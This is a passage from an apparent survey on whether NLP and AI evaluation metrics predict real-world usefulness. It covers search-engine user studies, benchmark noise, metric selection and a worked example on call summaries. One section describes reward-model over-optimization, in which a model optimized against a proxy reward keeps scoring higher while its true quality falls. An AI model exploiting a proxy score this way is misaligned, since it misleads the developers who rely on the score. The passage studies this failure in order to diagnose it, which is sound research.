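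Epoch AI studied the work of 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, they produced changes that language models estimated would take an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the contributors would have built less or built it differently.

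A company that codes faster does not necessarily produce more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

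## Why some metric gains carry over and others do not

The table takes one test from each of the nine areas covered so far.

| Study | Metric | Criterion | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headden and colleagues | Many-to-one tagging accuracy | Unsupervised parsing scores | Taggers and settings | Tau of −0.09 to 0.26 |
| Moghe and colleagues | BLEU and COMET-DA | Success of an English-only program | Single sentences | Correlations of 0.08 to 0.24 |
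| Pu and colleagues | ROUGE-1 | People's work from summaries | Eight systems | 0.89 to 0.98 for questions, 0.40 to 0.48 for similarity |
| Gong and colleagues | Theory-of-mind scores | Users' rankings of replies | Versions of one model | No significant preference |
| Swaminathan and colleagues | F1 | Time to review crisis messages | One classifier, before and after | Minutes instead of hours, but no rival classifier |
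| Katô and Miyao | WEAT with matched word lists | Gaps in an application's errors | 45 sets of word vectors | 0.83 to 0.91 for coreference, −0.23 to 0.33 for hate speech |
| Gevers and Daelemans | Commonsense benchmarks | Eight other language tasks | 23 models | Clearly better predictions for two tasks |
| Bean and colleagues | Medical exam questions | Conditions and actions people chose | 30 pairings of model and scenario | Largely uncorrelated |
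| METR | SWE-bench Verified | Maintainers' acceptance | Five models | Acceptance 24 points lower, same model first |

The last column mixes results for whole systems with results for single sentences, so readers can't use it to rank the metrics. In five of the tests the criterion depended on what people did or chose, and in the other four it was another automatic score. Neither kind was consistently easier to predict. Four mechanisms explain more of the pattern than the type of criterion does: the metric omits something the task needs, people or programs adapt to the system's output or fail to use it, the systems are too similar to tell apart, or developers optimize the metric itself.

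### Qualities the metric omits

Every metric omits something, and the omission does harm when the systems being compared differ in the omitted quality. Training one parser on more text probably improved most aspects of its output together, including those the parsing score missed, and protein extraction improved too. In the wind forecasts, BLEU scores matched readers' judgments much more closely once Reiter and Belz left out the two programs that chose their own content.

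A metric can even improve while downstream performance gets worse, when a design choice helps a quality the metric measures but harms one it doesn't. For example, widening the context window of word vectors raised most similarity scores but made tagging worse.

Researchers can test whether an omission causes poor agreement by adding the missing quality to the metric and seeing whether agreement improves. Agreement improved when Chiu and colleagues used a test that rewards only near-synonyms, and when Katô and Miyao matched the word lists for coreference. Matching the lists did little to improve agreement for hate speech, so mismatched words were probably not the main problem there.

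### Searchers who work around a weak engine

A metric can accurately measure the quality of a system's output and still fail to predict the outcome for users, because people adapt to the system. The best-known evidence comes from search engines. Researchers usually test an engine by running a batch of stored queries, without users, and comparing the results with documents that assessors judged relevant. A common score, average precision, ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top.

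Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, tested whether a better batch score helps people. They compared two formulas for ranking documents, the older TF*IDF and the newer Okapi. Okapi's average precision was 81% higher on 14 earlier topics. Twelve librarians and twelve graduate students then searched a newspaper archive for answers to six questions, such as which countries import Cuban sugar. Each participant had 20 minutes per question and used each formula for three questions.

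The documents searchers saved covered 39% of the known answers with Okapi and 33% with TF*IDF, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.23). The searchers' relative gain of 18.2% was close to Okapi's 17.6% gain in average precision on the same six topics, but the two gains came largely from different topics. All of the searchers' gain came from the sugar question, while more than half of the net batch gain came from a question about falling birth rates, on which searchers did no better with Okapi. This suggests that the batch gain did not fully carry over, rather than that it did and the study was too small to confirm it.

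Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, ran a similar comparison in which people answered factual questions. Smith and Kantor (2008), in *User Adaptation*, report that the participants answered the same share correctly with both engines but sent three times as many queries with the weaker one.

Smith and Kantor had 36 people use Google to find good sources on 12 topics, and deliberately gave some of them worse results for four of the topics. For those four, one group saw the normal results, another saw results starting at rank 300, and a third saw mostly low-ranked results. The groups with poor results changed how they searched and did as well as the group with normal ones. With only 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Measuring only success also ignores effort, since someone who needs three times as many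 queries to find the same answer has a worse search engine.

Larger differences between search engines do affect what people find. In *The Good and the Bad System* (Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues, 2008), 56 people searched for documents on 56 topics. For each topic, the researchers picked the best and worst of three engines, with an average precision of 0.20 and 0.05. In seven minutes, people saved 3.4 relevant documents with the better engine and 2.2 with the worse one. The difference was not significant on the quarter of topics with the smallest relative gap in average precision (0.14 against 0.11). Turpin and Hersh's engines had a similar relative gap (0.35 against 0.27), which may be why they found no benefit.

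Picking the best engine for each topic exaggerates what a developer could gain by replacing one engine with another. The three engines' average scores ranged only from 0.09 to 0.16 across all the searches for which Al-Maskari and colleagues used them.

In *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) showed 296 online workers pairs of result lists side by side and asked which was better, giving them no chance to adapt. The workers tended to prefer the list with the higher score, even though both lists in a pair had the same number of relevant documents in the top ten. People can see a difference that they would work around in practice, so a preference test may support a metric that a test of task success does not, and both results can be correct.

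Programs can adapt too, as when a retrieval pipeline rewrites its queries to make up for a weak retriever. Conversely, a gain can reach users and go unused. In the Oxford trial, for example, chatbots named relevant conditions that participants left out of their answers. Interaction records can help distinguish these cases, since adaptation shows up as extra queries or time, and unused gains show up as good suggestions that nobody acts on.

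### Differences too small to measure

Even an unbiased metric ranks systems unreliably when they are nearly equal in quality. Suppose a metric's random errors have a standard deviation of one point. If the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of three points, the metric correlates with true quality at 0.95. If true quality has a standard deviation of only half a point, the correlation for the same metric drops to 0.45. This helps explain why ROUGE could order systems five points apart but not half a point apart.

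Benchmarks that mark each task as passed or failed have the same problem. If two coding agents get different results on 10% of 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a lead of less than about 2.8 points is not significant. Faulty tests add to the uncertainty. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, reports that the scores of neighboring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in its tests.

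Hu argues that harder tasks only postpone the problem and recommends giving partial credit. When Hu reran tasks from Terminal-Bench, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the test scores leave out. Finer scores make it easier to separate systems, but researchers still have to check that users care about the extra detail. Sometimes systems are also equally good for a task, as the eight summarizers in the study by Pu and colleagues may have been for choosing topic labels.

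### Scores used as targets

Developers also use metrics to train a system or select its outputs. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect for reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of responses to predict which response people will prefer. Developers then train a chatbot to score highly with the reward model.

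The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people, who would have been too expensive to ask throughout the experiment, and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

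In the simpler of their two methods, best-of-n, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The other method is reinforcement learning. Both shift the output away from what the original model would write. The researchers measured this shift by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, and called the square root of the divergence d. The gold reward followed these curves:

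Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps, and β reflects how quickly that benefit shrinks. The next table uses the best-of-n formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3 for the gold reward, and α = 1.2 and β = 0.05 for the proxy.

| Responses per prompt (n) | d | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
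| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.53 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.62 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 0.16 |

The gold reward peaks at d = α/2β = 1.67, or about 43 responses, and then falls while the proxy reward keeps rising, a pattern called over-optimization. A developer who saw only the proxy reward would think the system was still improving. The early gains are real, though, so a metric can be useful at first and become misleading with further optimization.

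Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies were barely better than chance.

Ordinary noise does not explain the decline. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, both with an average of zero. The expected gold reward is then a fixed share of the proxy reward:

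Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, the gold reward's share of the proxy reward's variance is 0.75, so a response with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold reward of 3. The expected gold reward is lower than the proxy reward, but the two still rise together. It would fall only for some other reason, such as a kind of response that the proxy systematically overrates.

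Reward models are usually tested on accuracy, which is how often they pick the response that people preferred. This test can easily miss rare bad responses that get high scores. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest possible score. Such responses appear in about 0.2% of random pairs, so they can lower accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. But a random set of 1,000 responses has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring response, would then choose it.

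A reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs is therefore incomplete evidence of how well the resulting chatbot will perform. However, Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Test results may thus be a fair way to compare reward models built in the same way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier research often treated the proxy as fixed, and instead treats the amount of preference data and the permitted distance from the original model as two separate budgets.

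Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences. Correcting for the length of responses did not prevent the decline. GPT-4 judged the responses. In both studies, then, a language model supplied the "true" reward, so neither can show when people would start to like the responses less.

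None of the nine tests in the table tracked users' results as optimization increased. CollabLLM's gains against simulated users carried over to people, which fits the rising part of the curve. Reinforcement learning on theory-of-mind stories raised Llama's benchmark accuracy but lowered its scores for ethical conduct. That could be over-optimization or a side effect of training on such a narrow task.

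### Mondal and Bhardwaj's three failures

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, explain the gap between benchmarks and usefulness differently. They examined 28 cases, mainly from education, healthcare, software and law, and identified three recurring failures:

- Proxy displacement means treating a convenient score as a measure of a complex quality without checking that it is one. They cite coding systems that did well on benchmarks but introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions.
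- Temporal collapse means mistaking short-term success for lasting ability. Students may finish exercises with a chatbot's help without learning to do them alone.
- Distributional concealment means that a good average hides failures for particular groups or settings.

Proxy displacement fits most of the failures in the nine areas, but this breadth makes it less useful for diagnosing them. It covers both code with faults that the tests can't detect and good medical advice that people don't use, and these problems need different remedies.

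The emergency call center's translation tool, which failed on Nepali written in Latin letters, fits distributional concealment. The studies in the nine areas provide almost no evidence about temporal collapse, because most of them measured a single session. The smoking-cessation and Kenyan trials followed people for longer, but neither tested whether anyone lost or gained a skill.

The three failures also leave out two of the mechanisms above, since they do not cover systems that are too close to separate or explain the search studies, in which people did better with a weak engine than its score suggested. Mondal and Bhardwaj selected cases in which systems had disappointed, so we can't tell from their list how often good scores lead to useful systems. Some of the cases do not involve generative AI, such as a hospital warning system that missed 67% of sepsis cases.

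### The case for intrinsic metrics

End-task scores also have problems as a replacement. In *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, Noah Smith argues that applications are an unstable basis for evaluation. Researchers disagree about how to evaluate applications, so judging a parser by its effect on translation would be subject to the faults of the translation metric. Applications also change fast, and few researchers care about a gain in an outdated one, because it may not carry over to newer systems.

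Evidence from several of the nine areas supports this argument. The parsers that did best at extracting biological events tended to do worse on negation, so the best parser would have depended on the application. The chatbots in the Oxford trial had much stronger successors by the time the results came out.

Smith is also skeptical of reference answers, because a high score shows only that a model reproduces what particular annotators wrote, given their training and the time they had. Smith notes that researchers mostly abandoned perplexity as a metric in the 1990s, when it became clear that lowering it did not reliably reduce speech recognition errors. The paper proposes an alternative that needs no annotation, in which one program corrupts real sentences and another must distinguish the corrupted versions from the originals.

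Hardt (2026), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, asks why benchmarks have driven progress despite their flaws. In an article of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt answers that model rankings carry over from one data set to another even when absolute scores don't. The main evidence comes from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a photograph. Researchers used noisy web data to build ImageNot, a data set that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the leading ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

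This is a good defense of using benchmarks to choose between designs, but Hardt says the stability does not extend to the broad benchmarks used for language models. One reason is that combining many tasks makes rankings sensitive to irrelevant changes. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tasks. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If we add two weak models that rank below both A and B on the tasks A won, but between B and A on the third, B leads with 1.67 to A's 2.00.

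The other reason is that some language models were trained on more material resembling the test than others were. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) corrects for this by giving every model the same additional training for a benchmark before testing. Two question-answering benchmarks ranked 61 models inconsistently before this training, but after it, rankings agreed closely across 24 benchmarks. These later rankings are more useful to a developer who plans to train the chosen model further than to someone who will use it as it is.

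Hardt's evidence also comes from comparing benchmarks with each other, so rankings could agree across all of them and still fail to reflect something users need. Even a correct ranking does not show how much the better system will help. In the protein studies, for example, a much more accurate parser improved extraction only a little.

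## How to choose a metric and check it

Dhar and Søgaard list six factors that researchers have suggested considering when choosing a metric: the system's sub-tasks, the difficulty of the task, whether to score components or the whole system, whether the metric's assumptions fit the task, whether people can interpret the score, and user satisfaction. Each factor can change which system a developer picks, and the factors sometimes favor different metrics.

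### Sub-tasks, difficulty and components

For the first suggestion, Dhar and Søgaard cite Sparck Jones, whose 1994 paper argues more broadly that evaluators should settle who wants the result and what they will use it for before choosing a measure. Take the imagined program that teaches architecture students to design houses. If the head of department wants to know whether it speeds up learning, the evaluator can time how long students take to produce an acceptable plan, one that follows planning rules and gives every room a door. If the teachers want to know whether students should type questions or use menus, the evaluator has to build a menu version, have judges rate the plans made with each version, and ask students how easy each was to use. The program could pass the first test even if menus would have worked better.

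Sparck Jones also distinguishes between a general quality, a measure of it and a procedure for applying the measure. For translation, the quality might be accuracy, the measure might be the share of sentences an editor has to change, and the procedure might include how the evaluator picks the texts. Two teams that agree on the quality and the measure can still get different results because they pick texts differently.

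Dhar and Søgaard credit the suggestion about difficulty to Thomas (1999), who worked on spoken translation. Babych, Elliott and Hartley (2004) show how much the choice of text matters in *Extending MT evaluation tools with translation complexity metrics*. They scored two commercial systems' English translations of three kinds of French text.

| Text | BLEU, System 1 | BLEU, System 2 |
|---|---|---|
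| EU policy paper | 18.7 | 13.2 |
| News reports | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| E-mails | 32.6 | 20.1 |

System 1 was ahead on every kind of text. But if one company published System 1's score on the policy paper and another published System 2's score on e-mails, a buyer would pick the wrong system.

Babych and colleagues propose adjusting scores for the difficulty of the source text, measured by its average number of syllables per word. This average correlated with BLEU at −0.93 for System 1 and −0.86 for System 2. But each correlation is based on only three kinds of text, so neither is significant at the 5% level, which would require a magnitude of at least 0.997. Testing both systems on the same texts is safer where possible.

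Dhar and Søgaard trace the choice between component scores and whole-system scores to Berthelin and colleagues (2001) and Giménez and Màrquez (2009). According to Sparck Jones, testing the whole system is the least problematic but explains the least, while testing one component explains more but may impose standards that don't matter in use. In the 2018 parsing contest, the overall winner across three applications came seventh on labeled attachment, a component score, so a developer who relied on that score would have passed it over. It makes sense to use whole-system scores to decide what to release and component scores to find out what to fix.

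### Assumptions, interpretability and satisfaction

Dhar and Søgaard cite Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) on assumptions. Di Eugenio and Glass examined kappa, the agreement score that PARADISE uses for task success. Suppose two people each label 100 customer calls as complaints or not, and agree on 90. If each labels 50 calls as complaints, kappa is 0.80, because they would agree on 50% by chance. If each labels only seven, kappa falls to 0.23, because chance agreement rises to 87%.

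A team that required a kappa of 0.70 would keep the first set of labels and discard the second. Discarding it is right if the team needs to identify the complaints, because the two people agreed on only two of them. If the team only needs to count complaints, the requirement is too strict, since both people counted seven.

Flach (2019), in *Performance Evaluation in Machine Learning*, points out that evaluating a classifier by accuracy or F1 assumes that the mix of classes in the test set is meaningful and that the classifier's threshold is fixed. Using F1 also assumes that correctly rejected cases have no value. AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, is suitable when the threshold may change. Of 32 papers that reported AUC at a large machine-learning conference in 2018, 21 also reported accuracy. Flach would like authors to state their intended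 use and choose a metric that suits it.

McCowan and colleagues (2004) made the suggestion about interpretability in a study of speech recognition. Word error rate looks like a percentage of words, but a recognizer that writes "yes it is" when the caller only said "yes" has an error rate of 200%. The metric also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. If one recognizer drops ten of every 100 words spoken and another adds ten, both have an error rate of 10%. The first has a recall of 90%, while the second has a recall of 100% but lower precision, because 9% of its output is wrong. The second is better for searching recordings for a product name, since it doesn't miss any spoken words.

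A score that is easier to interpret is not always more suitable. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (2020) responds to complaints that F1 has no intuitive meaning by converting it to a share, TP / (TP + FP + FN). For the clinic's classifier A, this is 60/120, so half of the messages that were urgent or flagged were both. For B, it is 90/310, or 29%. The conversion never changes the order of two classifiers, so A would still score higher even if the clinic needs B.

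For user satisfaction, Dhar and Søgaard cite three papers. The most recent, by Tahri and colleagues (2023), is about moving from benchmarks to real searches for scientific publications. In the e-mail test by Babych and colleagues, 26 business users rated how usable the translations were "for getting business done", before and after each system got a dictionary update. System 2's BLEU score rose by 12.5 points and System 1's by only 3.2. Yet usability rose more for System 1, from 2.51 to 3.14 out of 5, than for System 2, from 2.35 to 2.73. The BLEU figures are rough because the test used only 36 e-mails, but a company relying on them to decide which update had helped its staff more would have picked the wrong one.

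### Where the principles conflict

*Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) lists desirable mathematical properties of classification measures and proves that no measure can have them all. It proposes a family of measures, including the Matthews correlation coefficient, that have every property but one. A developer still has to decide which property to give up based on how the measure will be used.

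A metric that is easier to interpret can be less accurate. For example, BLEU is easier to inspect than COMET but agrees less well with human ratings. A team can use both, ranking systems with COMET and using BLEU to look for the cause of a change.

User satisfaction can conflict with task success, as when doctors preferred graphs but made better diagnoses from text. Task success should count for more when a mistake harms someone, especially if the user may never discover the mistake. Satisfaction should count for more when users can judge the result and can stop using the system.

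Scores from a metric that closely fits one task are also hard to compare across tasks. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) uses decision theory to argue that the metric must depend on the problem. The score it proposes is much like expected cost but also counts the value of correct decisions. Two clinics with different costs would therefore use different metrics, and a public leaderboard could serve at most one of them. If researchers published the counts of each outcome as well as a score, each clinic could apply its own costs.

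### Testing reliability and validity

Whatever the reasons for choosing a metric, a team should check how it behaves. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics*, adapt methods that educational researchers use to check exams. They propose four checks, the first two of reliability (the share of the variation between systems' scores that is real rather than noise) and the last two of validity:

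- Stability is whether the metric gives the same output the same score twice. Metrics such as ROUGE always do, but a language model used as a judge may not.
- Consistency is whether different test items rank the systems similarly.
- Construct validity is whether scores for the same quality agree across methods and scores for different qualities stay distinct.
- Concurrent validity is agreement with a trusted measure, such as expert ratings.

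Xiao and colleagues applied the checks to 16 metrics, using the SummEval data for 17 systems. Some of the metrics based on language models had stability below 0.9, the usual standard for good reliability. They recommend averaging several runs of such metrics.

Consistency also gives a rough idea of how large a difference has to be. The standard error of a system's score is

standard deviation of the systems' scores × √(1 − reliability)

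METEOR, a word-overlap metric, had a consistency of 0.966, and its rescaled scores had a standard deviation of 0.38 across all 17 systems. The standard error of a score is therefore 0.38 × √(1 − 0.966) = 0.07. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a difference of less than 0.07 between two systems is of little interest, but that threshold is too low because both scores contain error. The standard error of the difference is 0.07 × √2 = 0.10, so two systems have to be about 0.19 apart, or half the standard deviation, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

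The check of construct validity raised doubts about the experts' ratings as well as the metrics. Different experts' ratings of coherence correlated at 0.69 to 0.81, but a single expert's ratings of coherence and relevance correlated almost as strongly, at 0.65 to 0.71. The experts may not have been separating the two qualities. If so, a metric trained on their ratings wouldn't separate them either.

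When a GPT-4 judge was asked to score coherence, its scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but at 0.75 with both their fluency ratings and their relevance ratings. With 17 systems, a gap of 0.10 could easily be chance, but the result is no evidence that the judge measures coherence in particular. This matters little for choosing the best summarizer overall, but a developer who relies on the score to fix incoherent summaries could end up improving something else.

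Xiao and colleagues say their framework leaves out predictive validity, and they encourage others to collect data on real-world performance. A metric could therefore pass all four of the framework's checks and still not predict whether a summary helps its reader.

### Which scores can be averaged

Flach looks at what kind of scale a score is on, because the scale determines which calculations make sense. Prices are on a ratio scale, so an item that costs twice as much in pounds also costs twice as much in euros. Celsius temperatures are on an interval scale, where differences are meaningful but ratios are not, so 100 degrees is not twice as hot as 50. On an ordinal scale, only the order is meaningful. Averaging is the calculation researchers most often get wrong.

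Flach tests an average by looking at what happens when two test sets are merged. If the sets are the same size, the accuracy on the merged set is the plain average of the two accuracies. The F1 on the merged set is instead a weighted average, and the weights depend on how many cases the classifier flagged in each set. The next table shows two invented classifiers at two call centers with ten urgent calls each.

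| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Center 1: found, missed, false alarms | 10, 0, 0 | 6, 4, 5 |
| Center 1: F1 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Center 2: found, missed, false alarms | 5, 5, 45 | 6, 4, 5 |
| Center 2: F1 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Average of the two F1 scores | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| F1 of all calls together | 0.38 | 0.57 |

C scores slightly higher on average F1 but much lower when the calls are combined, because its 45 false alarms all fall in the center where its F1 is already low. Flach calls plain averages of F1 scores incoherent and recommends adding up the counts first. A company that wants both centers to matter equally, whatever their size, could instead average the cost of errors per call, which stays meaningful when averaged.

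Flach admits that this theory is at an early stage, and the paper's two general claims about which measures can be averaged are conjectures.

### Frameworks from 2025 and 2026

Dhar and Søgaard mention two 2025 papers, by Salaudeen and colleagues and by Wallach and colleagues, that apply construct validity to AI evaluation. Checking construct validity can reveal that a benchmark measures something other than what it is meant to measure. For example, Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracked reasoning more than bias.

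*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps with this kind of check. A user describes a task in plain language, and the tool finds relevant test items in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. The user might find that a "programming" benchmark has many Python items but very few on Go. The user can also check whether different sets of relevant items rank models the same way. On questions about Hinduism, some models that led on one benchmark came almost last on items from another.

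Diddee and colleagues report that ten NLP practitioners usually judged the tool's results to be relevant. A language model rated about 89% of the results as relevant for broad topics but only 56% for specific requests such as winter gardening tips, which are closer to what a buyer would ask. Even a relevant benchmark may still fail to predict usefulness.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a four-stage process that starts with people instead of benchmarks. Evaluators list who the system affects and what each group wants, decide what would count as an improvement for each group, predict how the system might change people's abilities over time, and then measure those changes. They define utility as a person's ability after using the system minus their ability before, reported separately for each group. The "before" ability can be measured in the same person at an earlier date, which shows lasting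 change, or by having people work without the system now, which shows immediate help.

Their main example is an invented company that considers giving a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The seller reports that engineers finish tickets 32% faster. The four-stage process gives a benefit of 0.4 for senior engineers, but a loss of 0.3 for juniors, who learn less, and a loss of 0.5 for security review. The numbers are all hypothetical, and the paper doesn't test whether the process leads to better decisions. Mondal and Bhardwaj do answer several objections, including that long studies cost too much. They reply that simulated users could shorten the studies if researchers first calibrate the simulations against real deployments. The Oxford trial shows why calibration is necessary, because its simulated patients named a relevant condition far more often than real people did.

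In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (June 2026), Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues proposed ranking AI agents by "predictive validity", which they define as the correlation between rankings on a benchmark and rankings on new tasks. They suggest three kinds of new task. The easiest is a held-out sample from the same benchmark. A harder one tests, for example, whether agents ranked on cooling equipment keep their order on hydraulic pumps. The hardest rewords the questions or adds irrelevant details.

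A correlation describes a whole ranking, so it can't score a single agent. Patel and colleagues propose a formula that takes an agent's average score and subtracts two penalties, one for a rank that changes between tests and one for uneven results across tasks. They have not yet set the weights or run the main experiment.

Patel and colleagues' existing evidence comes from a contest with 149 teams. Rankings on the public and hidden tests correlated at 0.69 for the 20 teams compared on planning and at −0.13 for the 13 compared on carrying out tasks. The second figure is so uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 0.45) that they call it only suggestive. Planning scores also fell by an average of 11.3 points on the hidden test.

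Their position requires, among other conditions, that most such correlations fall below 0.85. That seems too easy to meet, because random error in the scores lowers a correlation even when the true ranking carries over perfectly. A larger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that every test stays within the same family of benchmarks. They have no data on whether a higher-ranked agent causes fewer false alarms at a factory or has its decisions overruled less often.

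### Combining human judgments with automatic scores

Teams that trust human judgments more than any metric may still want to use one to save money. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) shows how much a metric can save.

Suppose a system has written 10,000 summaries, and people rate a random 100 of them at 4.0 out of 5 on average. An automatic metric averages 0.56 on those 100 but 0.50 on all 10,000, so the sample was probably a little better than average. If ratings in the sample rise by 2 points for each 1-point rise in the metric, the corrected estimate of the average rating for all 10,000 is 4.0 − 2 × (0.56 − 0.50) = 3.88. If the metric is unrelated to the ratings, the correction is close to zero, so a bad metric does little harm as long as people rate a random sample.

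The saving depends on r, the correlation between the metric and the average rating that many people would give each output. If raters made no random errors, the correction would multiply the variance of the estimate by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.3 would therefore save 9% of the ratings, and halving the number would take a correlation of 0.71. Real raters are noisy, which reduces the saving:

Saving = r² / (1 + γ)

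Here γ is the variance from rater noise divided by the variance in true quality between outputs. For overall ratings of summaries, γ was 1.0, so a metric with a correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of ratings needed by only 4.5%, and even a perfect metric would halve it.

Chaganty and colleagues measured savings of 7% to 13% on summaries and answers to questions. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric can guarantee lower variance, so larger savings require a better metric or less noisy judgments.

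Asking people to correct a summary instead of rating it reduced the noise, cutting γ from 1.0 to 0.36, but an edit cost $0.40 and a rating $0.15. For the same precision relative to the differences in quality between summaries, a team would need about a third fewer edits than ratings but would pay about 80% more. Editing is worth the extra money only if the amount of editing is closer than a rating to what the team wants to know.

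The question-answering results also show why the researchers did not simply trust the metric. About three quarters of the distinct correct answers had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5, and the raters judged only 73.5% of the reference answers correct.

This method gives a better estimate of whatever people judge, which may be only how good a summary looks. A team can also use the same correction with an outcome that is hard to record, such as whether a reader acted on the right facts.

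### A worked example: summaries of customer calls

Suppose a company has a tool that summarizes customers' phone calls and is thinking of replacing it. The main user is the employee who takes the customer's next call, and the decision is whether to switch to a new version. (A manager who uses the summaries to count complaints would need a different test.)

The company first needs a criterion. It could check whether the customer has to repeat something they explained in the previous call. This is a better criterion than employees' ratings, which would be easy to collect, because the clinical studies showed that people can believe a summary saves time when it doesn't. The company should also count how often an employee acts on a false statement in a summary, because a shorter call is no benefit if the customer gets the wrong refund.

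The company then runs a small pilot with perhaps 200 follow-up calls. Two people listen to each recording and mark whether the customer had to repeat anything. The company checks how often they agree, especially on the calls that either of them marked. It also checks how often employees open the summary, since a better summary can't help someone who doesn't read it. The calls should be real, because scripted tests can make a system look better than it is. Patel and colleagues describe an industrial benchmark on which success fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when the questions used the vaguer wording of equipment operators.

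Say the pilot shows that customers repeat themselves in 30% of follow-up calls. The company can test candidate metrics on six versions it might realistically use, including the current one. It leaves out any that are obviously broken, because a very bad version would make every metric look accurate. It randomly assigns 1,250 follow-up calls to each version. People can listen to a random sample while a language model labels the rest, and the company applies the correction from Chaganty and colleagues. The final repetition rates are 24%, 26%, 28%, 30%, 32% and 34%. Even if people labeled every call, a difference of less than about 3.6 points could be due to chance, so the company compares only the ten pairs of versions that are at least 4 points apart.

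The candidate metrics are ROUGE, a language model's rating from 1 to 5, and a checklist score. The checklist score is the share of key facts that a summary states correctly, such as the customer's problem, what the employee promised and what should happen next. Suppose the checklist orders nine of the ten pairs correctly, the language model's rating seven and ROUGE six. Six versions provide little evidence, so the company also checks whether, within each version, customers repeated themselves more often in calls that followed summaries with lower checklist scores. If they did, the checklist is a reasonable choice for everyday development.

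The company then works out the smallest gain that matters. The new version costs $500 a month more to run, and an hour of an employee's time costs $30, so the new version has to save about 1,000 minutes a month to break even. If each repetition takes two minutes, it has to prevent 500 of them. With 10,000 follow-up calls a month, that means cutting the repetition rate from 30% to 25%. If all the new versions cost the same, the one at 24% probably pays for itself, while the one at 26% probably reduces repetition but not by enough to cover its cost.

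To use this threshold in development, the company has to convert it into checklist points. If repetition fell by 4 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the checklist score across the six versions, a 5-point reduction in repetition corresponds to a rise of about 12 checklist points. Developers can discard a change that adds only two or three points and has no other benefit, and save live trials for changes that come close to 12.

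This conversion may stop working once developers tune the tool to raise its checklist score. The tool might learn to include every fact it can find, which would raise the score but make the summary too long to read before answering the phone, the same kind of over-optimization seen with reward models. The company should therefore run a new randomized trial of the tuned version against the old one and have people read some of the highest-scoring summaries, where scores are most likely to have risen without the summaries getting better. It should repeat the trial when it changes the underlying language model or begins taking a new kind of call, and report the results separately for groups such as callers who speak another language.
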